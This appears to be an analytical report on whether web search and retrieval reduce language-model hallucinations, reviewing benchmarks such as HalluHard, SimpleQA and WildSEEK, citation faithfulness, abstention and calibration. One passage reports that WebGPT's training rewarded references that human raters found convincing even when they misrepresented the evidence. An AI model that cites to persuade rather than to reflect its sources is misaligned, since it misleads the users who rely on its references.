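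Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved in this way, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. But the test measures how many citations a few planted matching words can move, and ordinary passages contain no planted words. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) devised the test in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they didn't run the same prompts without the planted words for comparison.

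Some developers restrict how a model can cite. Anthropic's citation feature splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs pointers to those sentences, and the software copies out the text. An earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". This rules out invented quotations, but the cited sentence may still not support the claim. For example, a pointer from "the sky is blue" to the sentence "The grass is green" would be valid. In the current version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data to check that every field has a citation, because the feature doesn't guarantee one.

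A system can also write the answer first, then search for passages that match each claim and cite them. Anthropic's research system does this with a separate "CitationAgent", which receives the finished report and the documents. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter model. Expert annotators found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of answers with citations added during writing. The later pass can consider the whole draft, which may explain the difference. But 37% of the answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing had citations that were invented or fell outside the reference set, so neither approach did well with a model of this size.

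Matching afterwards can show that a source agrees with a claim, but not that the claim came from it. The problem is worst when the system also fetches the documents afterwards, as 18% of the methods using outside evidence do, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). In that case, the model wrote its answer without the document in its prompt, so the citation resembles Alfred's case, where good evidence played no part in the belief. Another approach traces sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this takes extra computation and serves more to interpret the answer than to help produce it.

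A system can also pick quotations first and then write from them, as WebGPT did. Once it stopped browsing, it received only the question and its saved quotations to write the answer. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), as *LAQuer* (2025) describes it, the model highlights relevant passages in the sources, groups them by planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The resulting citations are short enough to cut fact-checking time by almost half.

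This guarantees that the quoted words exist and were available to the model when it generated the answer. The model can still paraphrase them badly or add something from training, and the quotations can be a biased selection. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT's remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining material. They also report that training rewarded references that human raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. A quotation can also come from a bad source. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT generated the answer that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

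Verbatim quotation alone doesn't give the same guarantee. GopherCite, a DeepMind system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe, wrote the claim first and the quotation second:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Here c is the set of retrieved documents. The first factor is the probability of the answer before any quotation exists, and the second is the probability of a quotation given that answer. When GopherCite was quoting, the software allowed only exact text from the documents. Without that constraint, about a quarter of its quotations contained a mistake. Menick and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim.

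GopherCite also used a second model, trained on people's preferences, to score several candidate answers to each question. The system showed the highest-scoring answer, or declined to answer if that score was too low. Human raters found 80% of its answers to a selection of Natural Questions both plausible and supported. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, that share rose to 90% of the answers it still gave.

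An answer can pass a checker of this kind and still be false, because the checker only compares the answer with the evidence, and the evidence may be false. The checker can also misjudge whether the evidence supports a claim. When Amani and colleagues used models to judge whether web pages supported claims, people agreed with 93% of the verdicts. At that rate, an answer containing 30 claims would have about two disputed verdicts. A check that covers only citations would also skip any claim without one. At least 15% to 20% of the claims in their study matched neither the cited pages nor the other search results, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

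### Where the tie breaks

The Nobel question can go wrong at any of these points:

- The search misses the right page. It returns an article on how the committee votes, but not the announcement.
- The system finds the page but doesn't read all of it. The announcement names Fosse near the end, and the tool returns only the opening paragraphs.
- The model misreads the page. An article lists Murakami among the bookmakers' favourites, and the model writes that he won.
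- The page is false. The model accurately repeats a hoax announcing a prize for Murakami.
- The model answers from training instead. The announcement is in the prompt, but the model names Annie Ernaux, who won the year before.
- The citation lands on the wrong claim. The model correctly writes that Fosse was born in Haugesund, but cites the prize announcement, which doesn't mention his birthplace.

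## Does access to search reduce false statements?

The most direct test is to give one model the same questions with and without search. In published results, the effect of search ranges from eliminating almost all false statements to making no measurable difference. Much of this variation seems to come from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

### Short questions with one answer

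Search works best on SimpleQA, the short factual questions from the closed-book comparison. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-5-thinking's accuracy rises from 55% closed-book to 95.1% with web search. Error per question fell from 40% to at most 4.9%, counting every answer that wasn't correct as a confident error. About 3% of the benchmark's questions or answers are probably faulty, so a model can hardly do much better.

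In OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-4o scored 44% without search, while GPT-4o Search Preview, a version with search built in, scored 90%. The two aren't quite the same model apart from search, but a 46-point gap leaves little doubt that search improves the score.

These questions suit search unusually well because each has one short, undisputed answer. Once the search returns a page containing that answer, the model only has to copy a name or a date.

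Google's FACTS benchmark also tests models with and without access to search, but it uses different questions for each. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% without search and 73.2% with it, and concludes that all models do much better when they can search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the search part focuses on obscure subjects and questions that need several linked facts, because these are hard to answer without the web. Claude's 43-point gap therefore reflects both access to search and the difference in questions.

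### Biographies and explanations

OpenAI ran its long-answer prompts with browsing off and with browsing on. LongFact-Concepts asks about broad concepts, LongFact-Objects asks about specific things such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The table gives the percentage of factual claims that the grader, o3, found wrong, as read from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. This reading assumes that the bars follow the order of the legends, which fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings.

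| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing lowered the error rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It helped most with biographies, where it removed 73% to 86% of the errors. Biographies are full of arbitrary facts such as dates, places and job titles. Answers about broad concepts had fewer errors to remove, and o4-mini did slightly worse on them with browsing.

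o4-mini made ten times as many errors in biographies as its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with browsing off, and five times as many with browsing on. On all three sets of prompts, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing. The changes OpenAI made between the two generations improved accuracy more here than web access did. o3 was also the grader, but this doesn't undermine the comparison much, since a model grading its own answers would more likely miss its mistakes, which would lower o3's measured error count.

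Error rates of about 1% also depend on the prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were wrong in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on. Those claims were graded differently, and there are no matching figures with browsing off, but the results suggest that prompts about notable people and textbook concepts are easier than the ones users type.

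### Questions that people actually ask

On everyday questions, search made little difference to the factual accuracy of two of three recent models. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 requests for information from real chatbot conversations. It tested accuracy on those that a single source could settle, such as when the first child labour law passed, or whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin. An automatic fact-checker split each answer into claims, searched Google for evidence and gave a score from 0 to 1.

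| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Ceron and colleagues expected search to help but concluded that it doesn't do so consistently. Only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. However, they tested only whether scores were higher with search, so Claude's drop could not have counted as significant even if it were large. The results therefore don't show whether search made Claude worse or the drop was noise.

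GPT-5.4's result may have been flat because the model seldom searched. A related model, GPT-5.3-chat, searched for only 14% of Amani and colleagues' prompts. If search removes half of the errors on 14% of questions, the overall error rate falls by only about 7%, assuming that errors are equally common on all questions. GPT-5.4 drew on 802 different websites for these questions, while Claude drew on 5,844. GPT-5.4 may have searched less often, or it may have kept returning to the same sites.

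The quality of the websites doesn't explain the pattern. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets and other publishers, gave a high credibility rating to 77% of the informational sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved. Gemini gained the most of the three models but had the lowest share of highly rated sources, at 63%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and Ceron and colleagues suggest that small models might gain more from search because they know less. They call this speculation, since the companies don't publish the models' sizes. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports results consistent with this from a different kind of experiment, in which models had to find and correct errors in a text, with and without search results. Search consistently helped and left the models undecided less often, but the strongest models gained only marginally. Weaker models gained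 more, but could still do worse than the best models did without search.

### HalluHard

The largest effects on long answers come from HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026 because they thought older tests had become too easy. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations. In one legal question, a man on trial for assault had told a witness the night before that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away, and the model has to explain whether the witness can testify to that.

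Each conversation has three turns. After the first answer, another model plays the user, reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim, whether search is on or off.

A judging system then marks the answers on law, research and medicine in several steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims together with their citations, skipping hedges and statements of uncertainty.
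2. For each claim, another model searches Google for up to five rounds and opens the most promising web pages and PDFs in full.
3. The system keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it fully supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, a model with free access to web search takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For example, one claim described SimpleQA as covering time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced the benchmark. The paper is real, but SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers do not change over time, so the claim failed.

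For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for software packages, functions or settings that don't exist, such as a "dataframe" function imported from the Python library NumPy, and fails the answer if it finds even one.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per field. They used all 200 programming questions. They could compare answers with and without search for only two models, because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open-weight models' own interfaces had no search.

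| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The results for each field are more informative than the average, which combines shares of claims from three fields with a share of whole answers from the fourth. In research and medicine, the improvement is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

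Two of the eight rates rose with search: GPT-5.2-thinking went from 33.5% to 35.6% on law, and Opus from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding. Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm. The rise on law was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, based on about 1,500 claims each with and without search. The rise on coding was 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, based on 600 answers each. The true uncertainty is larger, because claims from the same conversation tend to fail together. For example, without search, between 4% and 20% of the bad references in a model's first answer to a research question appeared again in its later answers.

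On the legal questions, other settings matter as much as search. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on those questions was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of Opus's rise on coding came from Elixir, where its rate went from 23% to 32%, while its rate in R didn't change. The safer conclusion is that search had no detectable effect for GPT-5.2-thinking on law or for Opus on coding, which is still surprising given how much it helped elsewhere.

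The follow-up questions further complicate the comparison. The simulated user bases them on what the model has just written, so the two conditions share only the opening question. If search produces a more detailed first answer, the second question may be harder.

### Bad references and unsupported content

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The first two rows below are their figures. The third is all failed claims minus the bad references, and the fourth is what remains.

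| Per 100 claims on research questions | Opus, off | Opus, on | GPT-5.2-thinking, off | GPT-5.2-thinking, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsupported content | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Good reference, unsupported content | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Passed both checks | 16.0 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 47.4 |

The first two rows overlap heavily because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Both models cited far fewer bad references with search on, as expected when they can copy a title and its authors from a retrieved page.

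The two models differ in the third row. Search halved the number of claims that cite a real paper and misreport it for Opus, but for GPT-5.2-thinking that number only fell from 47 to 46 in every hundred. Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement on research questions, 21.7 of 22.7 points, came from the drop in bad references. The share of its real references that failed to support the claim fell from 66% to 49%, because search gave it many more real references. Someone checking the answer would still find almost as many real papers that don't support the claim, and those errors take the longest to find because the checker has to read the paper.

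Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many research papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results, so a model might have access to only a paper's title and abstract, not the detail it was citing the paper for. Second, Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often cited the papers themselves. If this is right, part of Claude's advantage came from citing sources it could open. No one has directly tested either explanation, which would require giving both models the same readable documents.

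HalluHard's hallucination rates include claims that may be true. The judge fails a claim if its source supports it only in part. For legal citations, it also fails a claim if the year or page number is wrong, even when it is obvious which case the model meant. A true statement with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination, as would the lucky guess about Jon Fosse. Without search, 84% of Opus's research claims fail, but that doesn't mean 84% are false. HalluHard shows that models support their claims much better with search, but it doesn't show how many of the claims were false with or without it.

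### Search and the request for citations

HalluHard requires citations both with and without search, so it measures how search affects a model that has to cite. Without search, the model must recall authors, titles and page numbers from training, which is much harder than recalling the fact itself. Some of the drop from 60.0% to 30.2% may reflect only that search makes it easier to write a correct reference. OpenAI's description of its browsing tests mentions no request for citations, and all but one of the reductions in those tests were smaller in percentage points. But the questions, models and graders also differed, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of requiring citations.

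A controlled experiment would test the same model on the same questions under four conditions, with search on or off and with or without an instruction to cite. It could show whether the instruction makes the model more careful, perhaps by leading it to drop claims it can't source, or only adds citations. No published study appears to have varied the instruction alone in this way.

Two recent papers come close to testing whether requiring a model to cite sources improves its own statements, but they vary something else. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), some prompts give a search-enabled model a claim it never made and ask for a source. Half of these claims contain an outdated value and half a current one, so the prompts test whether the model will attach a source to someone else's false statement.

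*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) put citations into the prompt instead of asking the models to provide them. Averaged over true and false claims, adding a citation raised the hallucination rate of all seven models, even when the citation was genuine. For true claims with genuine citations, the largest rise was 16 percentage points, for GPT-5.4 mini. These results may not hold when the model has to find the citations itself.

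There is more evidence on what happens when people ask for references and the model can't search. Asking a closed-book model for references gives it new opportunities for confident error, even if the rest of its answer stays the same, because each reference makes factual claims about a work's existence, title, authors and year. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2-thinking's research claims and 39% of Opus's had bad references in HalluHard.

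Some parts of a reference are harder to recall than others. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) asked open-weight models for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time and checked each field separately. Author names were wrong most often. Moonlight-16B and Mistral-Small-24B got fewer than one in ten right. Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply, apparently because a model starts with the works it recalls best.

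*GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of a reference list and the share of invented references across 13 models. This seems to count against the idea that the first few references in a list are more reliable than later ones, but the study's shortest lists had ten entries. If only the first two references are reliable, they make up 20% of a list of ten and 7% of a list of thirty, and other variation could easily hide a difference that small.

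Models that cite less may also invent fewer of the references they give. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave substantially fewer references per answer than the other models audited and had the lowest rates of invented references. The paper suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when they are confident. This would match gpt-5-thinking-mini's tendency to decline to answer on SimpleQA, but the audit compares different models, so it can't show that citing less made them more accurate.

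The measured rate of invented references also depends on the labels a study uses. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts closed-book references into existing, unresolved and fabricated, because an automatic check sometimes can't determine whether a work is real. If a study has only two labels and counts unresolved references as fabricated, a model can be marked wrong for citing a real but obscure conference paper.

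### Later system cards

OpenAI hasn't repeated its browsing comparison in its main 2026 cards. The July card for GPT-5.6 covers ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5, but it gives results for only one condition, so we can't tell from the card how search affects errors.

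OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adds two sets of prompts, one heavy on facts and one on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The grader could search the web, but the card doesn't state whether the answering model could, and again it doesn't compare results with search on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes back to using only conversations in which users had flagged an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at the fastest settings, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. This card doesn't compare results with search on and off either.

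Flagged conversations also favour newer models. The test includes them because an earlier model got something wrong, so the earlier model is tested on questions that it or a closely related model has already failed. A new model with the same overall error rate would fail on partly different questions, so it would look better on these. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but that warning doesn't cover this bias in the comparison.

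The strongest comparisons of long answers with and without search tested models from 2025. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* found that search helps strong models less. If that holds for newer models, which have more built-in knowledge, the benefit of search on common questions may have shrunk since 2025. There is less reason to expect a smaller benefit on obscure questions and recent events.

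### Judges that search the same web

In all of the tests of long answers, the judge is a model that searches the web. If the answering model can search too, and both find the hoax page announcing Haruki Murakami's Nobel Prize, the model gives a false answer and the judge approves it. A closed-book model's mistakes have no particular tendency to match the top search results, so the judge should catch more of them. Using the same web for answering and judging therefore makes search look somewhat better than it is. In HalluHard the hoax would pass by design, since the judge checks whether the cited page supports the claim.

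Judges also make the opposite mistake of failing true claims. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE, a widely used automatic checker, reads only the snippets that Google displays, so it can fail a true claim because the evidence is in a table or deep in a PDF. If a checker wrongly fails a fixed share of true claims, no model can score above a certain limit, and real improvements near that limit become hard to see. Ceron and colleagues' scores, all between 0.85 and 0.92, could partly reflect such a limit.

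Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

| Agreement on | Whether the reference is good | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
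| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

A judge that is wrong on roughly one claim in eight can't account for a fall from 84% to 30%, but its errors could matter for a change of two or three points. The sample is also small. The new judge's lead over SAFE on support comes to about seven claims, and nobody checked the legal or medical verdicts in this way. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT conversations agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader had usually spotted a real error. That may be so, but when the grader and people disagree on a quarter of claims, a difference between 1.1% and 0.7% in the browsing tests deserves little weight.

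### Counting claims

Search can lower the error rate per claim while increasing the number of false claims a reader sees. Suppose a closed-book answer contains 10 claims, 2 of them false, and an answer written with search contains 30 claims, 3 of them false. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the number of false claims rises from 2 to 3. Fan and colleagues sample five claims from every answer, which stops a model from lowering its error rate by padding some answers with easy claims but doesn't show how many false claims each answer contains.

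In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT conversations, answers from gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims, against 7.7 for o3. Combined with the error rates, these averages imply about one wrong claim in every three answers for gpt-5-thinking and slightly more than one in every answer for o3. The newer model made nearly as many correct claims, so its lower error rate wasn't merely the result of writing much less. The charts comparing browsing on and off give only rates, so they don't show whether browsing changed the length of answers.

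The two conditions can also differ in ways unrelated to sources. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with and without their vendors' search tools. Without search, each model answered in a single call. With search, three of the models went through a second call, so any change in their answers might come from the extra step. One way to avoid this is to freeze the search results and give every model the same pages, as *Retrieved but Not Read* does in some of its runs. This isolates how well a model reads, but it removes the model's choice of what to look for, which is part of using a search tool.

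Error rates per claim also leave out the questions that a model declines to answer. Fan and colleagues studied these separately, using 350 short questions about either obscure real things or invented ones. One was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real painting by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents an artwork that the researchers had made up. Models declined more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains a little information about obscure works, enough to prompt a guess, but none about invented ones.

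## What does a model do when its sources lack the answer?

A search often returns pages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. The model can then answer from what it learned in training, guess, or decline, as it could without any pages. In experiments, such pages still change how often a model answers and how confident it is, though studies disagree about whether they raise or lower each.

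### Sufficient context

RAG can fail because the retrieved text lacks the answer, or because the model mishandles text that contains it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by defining a text as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text.

The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a system can apply it without being given that answer. The hoax page announcing Haruki Murakami's Nobel Prize therefore counts as sufficient context, because it gives a definite and plausible answer. Inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

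To automate the labelling, Joren and colleagues first had people label 115 difficult pairs of question and text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of these labels. Labelling each pair by whether the text contained the correct answer matched only 81%, and this method requires knowing that answer.

They then used Gemini to label three larger sets of questions. FreshQA questions have answers that change over time, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions need several linked facts. The text was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions, which come with hand-picked web pages, but for only 45% of the MuSiQue questions.

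### Fewer abstentions with documents

Models declined to answer less often when they were given text, whether or not it was sufficient to answer the question. The share of questions declined fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject may raise a model's confidence.

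Declining less often isn't a fault in itself. Gemini declined 100% of the FreshQA questions closed-book, which is sensible because its training text may be out of date. With the web pages, it answered 89% of the questions correctly when the text was sufficient and 41% when it wasn't, so about 78% of all the questions went from an abstention to a correct answer.

Claude's figures are harder to trust. Its published accuracy on FreshQA implies that it answered about 64% of the questions correctly, which is impossible if it also declined 52%. The totals for the other two sets also exceed 100%, so the accuracy and abstention figures may come from different runs or scoring methods.

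The paper gives a full breakdown for Mistral 7B, a small open model. On MuSiQue, retrieval cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% and raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, so its wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, its abstentions rose from 7.6% to 9.2%, so retrieval doesn't always reduce abstention.

The 115 hand-labelled questions show more directly what happens when the answer is missing:

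| Model | Sufficient text: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient text: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| Gemma 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

All four models declined to answer at least half of the questions with insufficient text. Claude and Gemini still answered more than a third of these questions wrongly, while GPT-4o's error rate was barely higher than with sufficient text. Only 52 questions had insufficient text, so each accounts for about two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

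### An invented example

Retrieval can make a model both more and less prone to error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, first closed-book and then with retrieval. The search finds enough text to answer 700 of them.

| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 1,000 | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Retrieval, sufficient text | 700 | 630 | 42 | 28 |
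| Retrieval, insufficient text | 300 | 90 | 135 | 75 |
| Retrieval, total | 1,000 | 720 | 177 | 103 |

The model is wrong on 6% of the questions with sufficient text and 45% of those without. Its overall error per question is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of questions in each group:

0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 45% = 4.2% + 13.5% = 17.7%

Without retrieval, the model attempted 500 questions and got 150 wrong, which was 15% of all the questions and 30% of those it attempted. With retrieval, it attempted 897 and got 177 wrong. Retrieval therefore made confident errors more common overall, although the error rate per attempt fell to 19.7%.

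The result depends on how often the search finds sufficient text. If s is the share of questions with insufficient text, error per question is 6% × (1 − s) + 45% × s, which equals the closed-book 15% when s is about 23%. A search engine that found sufficient text for more than 77% of the questions would therefore also reduce error per question, even if the model's behavior didn't change.

Most people would still prefer the system with retrieval, which gives 370 more right answers and 27 more wrong ones. Under the scoring rule that penalizes mistakes, closed-book answering scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 13.7 times the credit for a right one. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 93%.

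The 300 questions with insufficient text account for 76% of the wrong answers. If the model declined all of them, its error per question would fall to 4.2%, but users would lose 90 right answers.

### Choosing which questions to answer

That loss can be large. On the three question sets, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. They had often learned the answer in training. A guess also has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and some texts supplied one needed fact that let the model fill in the rest. One text listed the actresses in a film but not their earlier television roles, which had to come from the model's training.

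Joren and colleagues therefore used sufficiency as one of two signals for deciding when to withhold an answer:

1. The model rates its own answer. Proprietary models give their two likeliest answers with a probability for each. Open models generate 20 answers, then judge several times whether each is correct.
2. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the text sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to questions with known answers, combines the rating and the label into a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong.
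4. The system withholds the answer if the risk is above a threshold that the developer sets.

As with GopherCite, a stricter threshold gives fewer but more accurate answers. Joren and colleagues compared this method with using the model's self-rating alone, with both answering the same number of questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised the share of answers that were correct by more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B on the same dataset, the gain exceeded 10% at the strictest thresholds. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18% of questions right, the label had zero weight in the regression and there was no gain.

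These gains are in addition to those from self-rating, so they understate the value of withholding answers in general. The method can also label a sufficient text insufficient when a question needs several facts. FLAMe reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and the text counts as sufficient only if at least one piece contains all the necessary facts.

### Questions that no page can answer

Sometimes a better search wouldn't help, because the question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Each type had answerable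 counterparts of similar length and subject.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the models correctly declined to answer an average of 54.7% of questions without search and 47.7% with it. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

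How often a model declines to answer an unanswerable question varies with what the search returns. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for such questions into those that seemed to support some answer and those that indicated there was none. A model declined 16% to 20% of the time when it received only the first kind, and 89% to 99% of the time when it received only the second. The second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the results, since people write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows. The questions in the two groups also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents.

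More searching didn't solve the problem. As Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. An agent that searches again whenever it finds nothing will eventually find something that looks like an answer.

### Calibration with retrieved text

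Withholding doubtful answers works only if the model's confidence carries some information about whether it is right. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, usually into ten bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (over bins m) (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.3 and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

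Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of useless text in a medical study, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They gave nine open models multiple-choice questions with no document, with an explanation supporting the right answer, or with three documents taken from unrelated questions. They used the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence, and measured adaptive calibration error, which differs from ECE mainly in avoiding bins with very few answers. The table shows results for four of the models on 2,206 questions, with documents placed before the question and calibration error in percentage points.

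| Model | No document: accuracy / error | Supporting document: accuracy / error | Unrelated documents: accuracy / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 51.5% / 5.6 | 86.1% / 9.8 | 51.8% / 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.2% / 12.1 | 89.5% / 8.6 | 47.3% / 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5% / 4.0 | 90.0% / 9.4 | 45.7% / 20.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.3% / 2.2 | 72.6% / 22.4 | 32.1% / 7.2 |

Giving Phi-3.5 documents unrelated to the question did not change its accuracy but made its calibration error six times as large. Its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 51% to 80%, even though the documents gave it no reason to be more confident.

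Ozaki and colleagues say that supporting documents improved calibration for Phi and Qwen, but their table shows this for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and not for Phi or the larger Qwen. Calibration error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Llama 2's error of 22.4 with a supporting document reflects underconfidence, since it was right 73% of the time but only about 50% confident on average. Phi's error with unrelated documents came from overconfidence, which produces confident errors.

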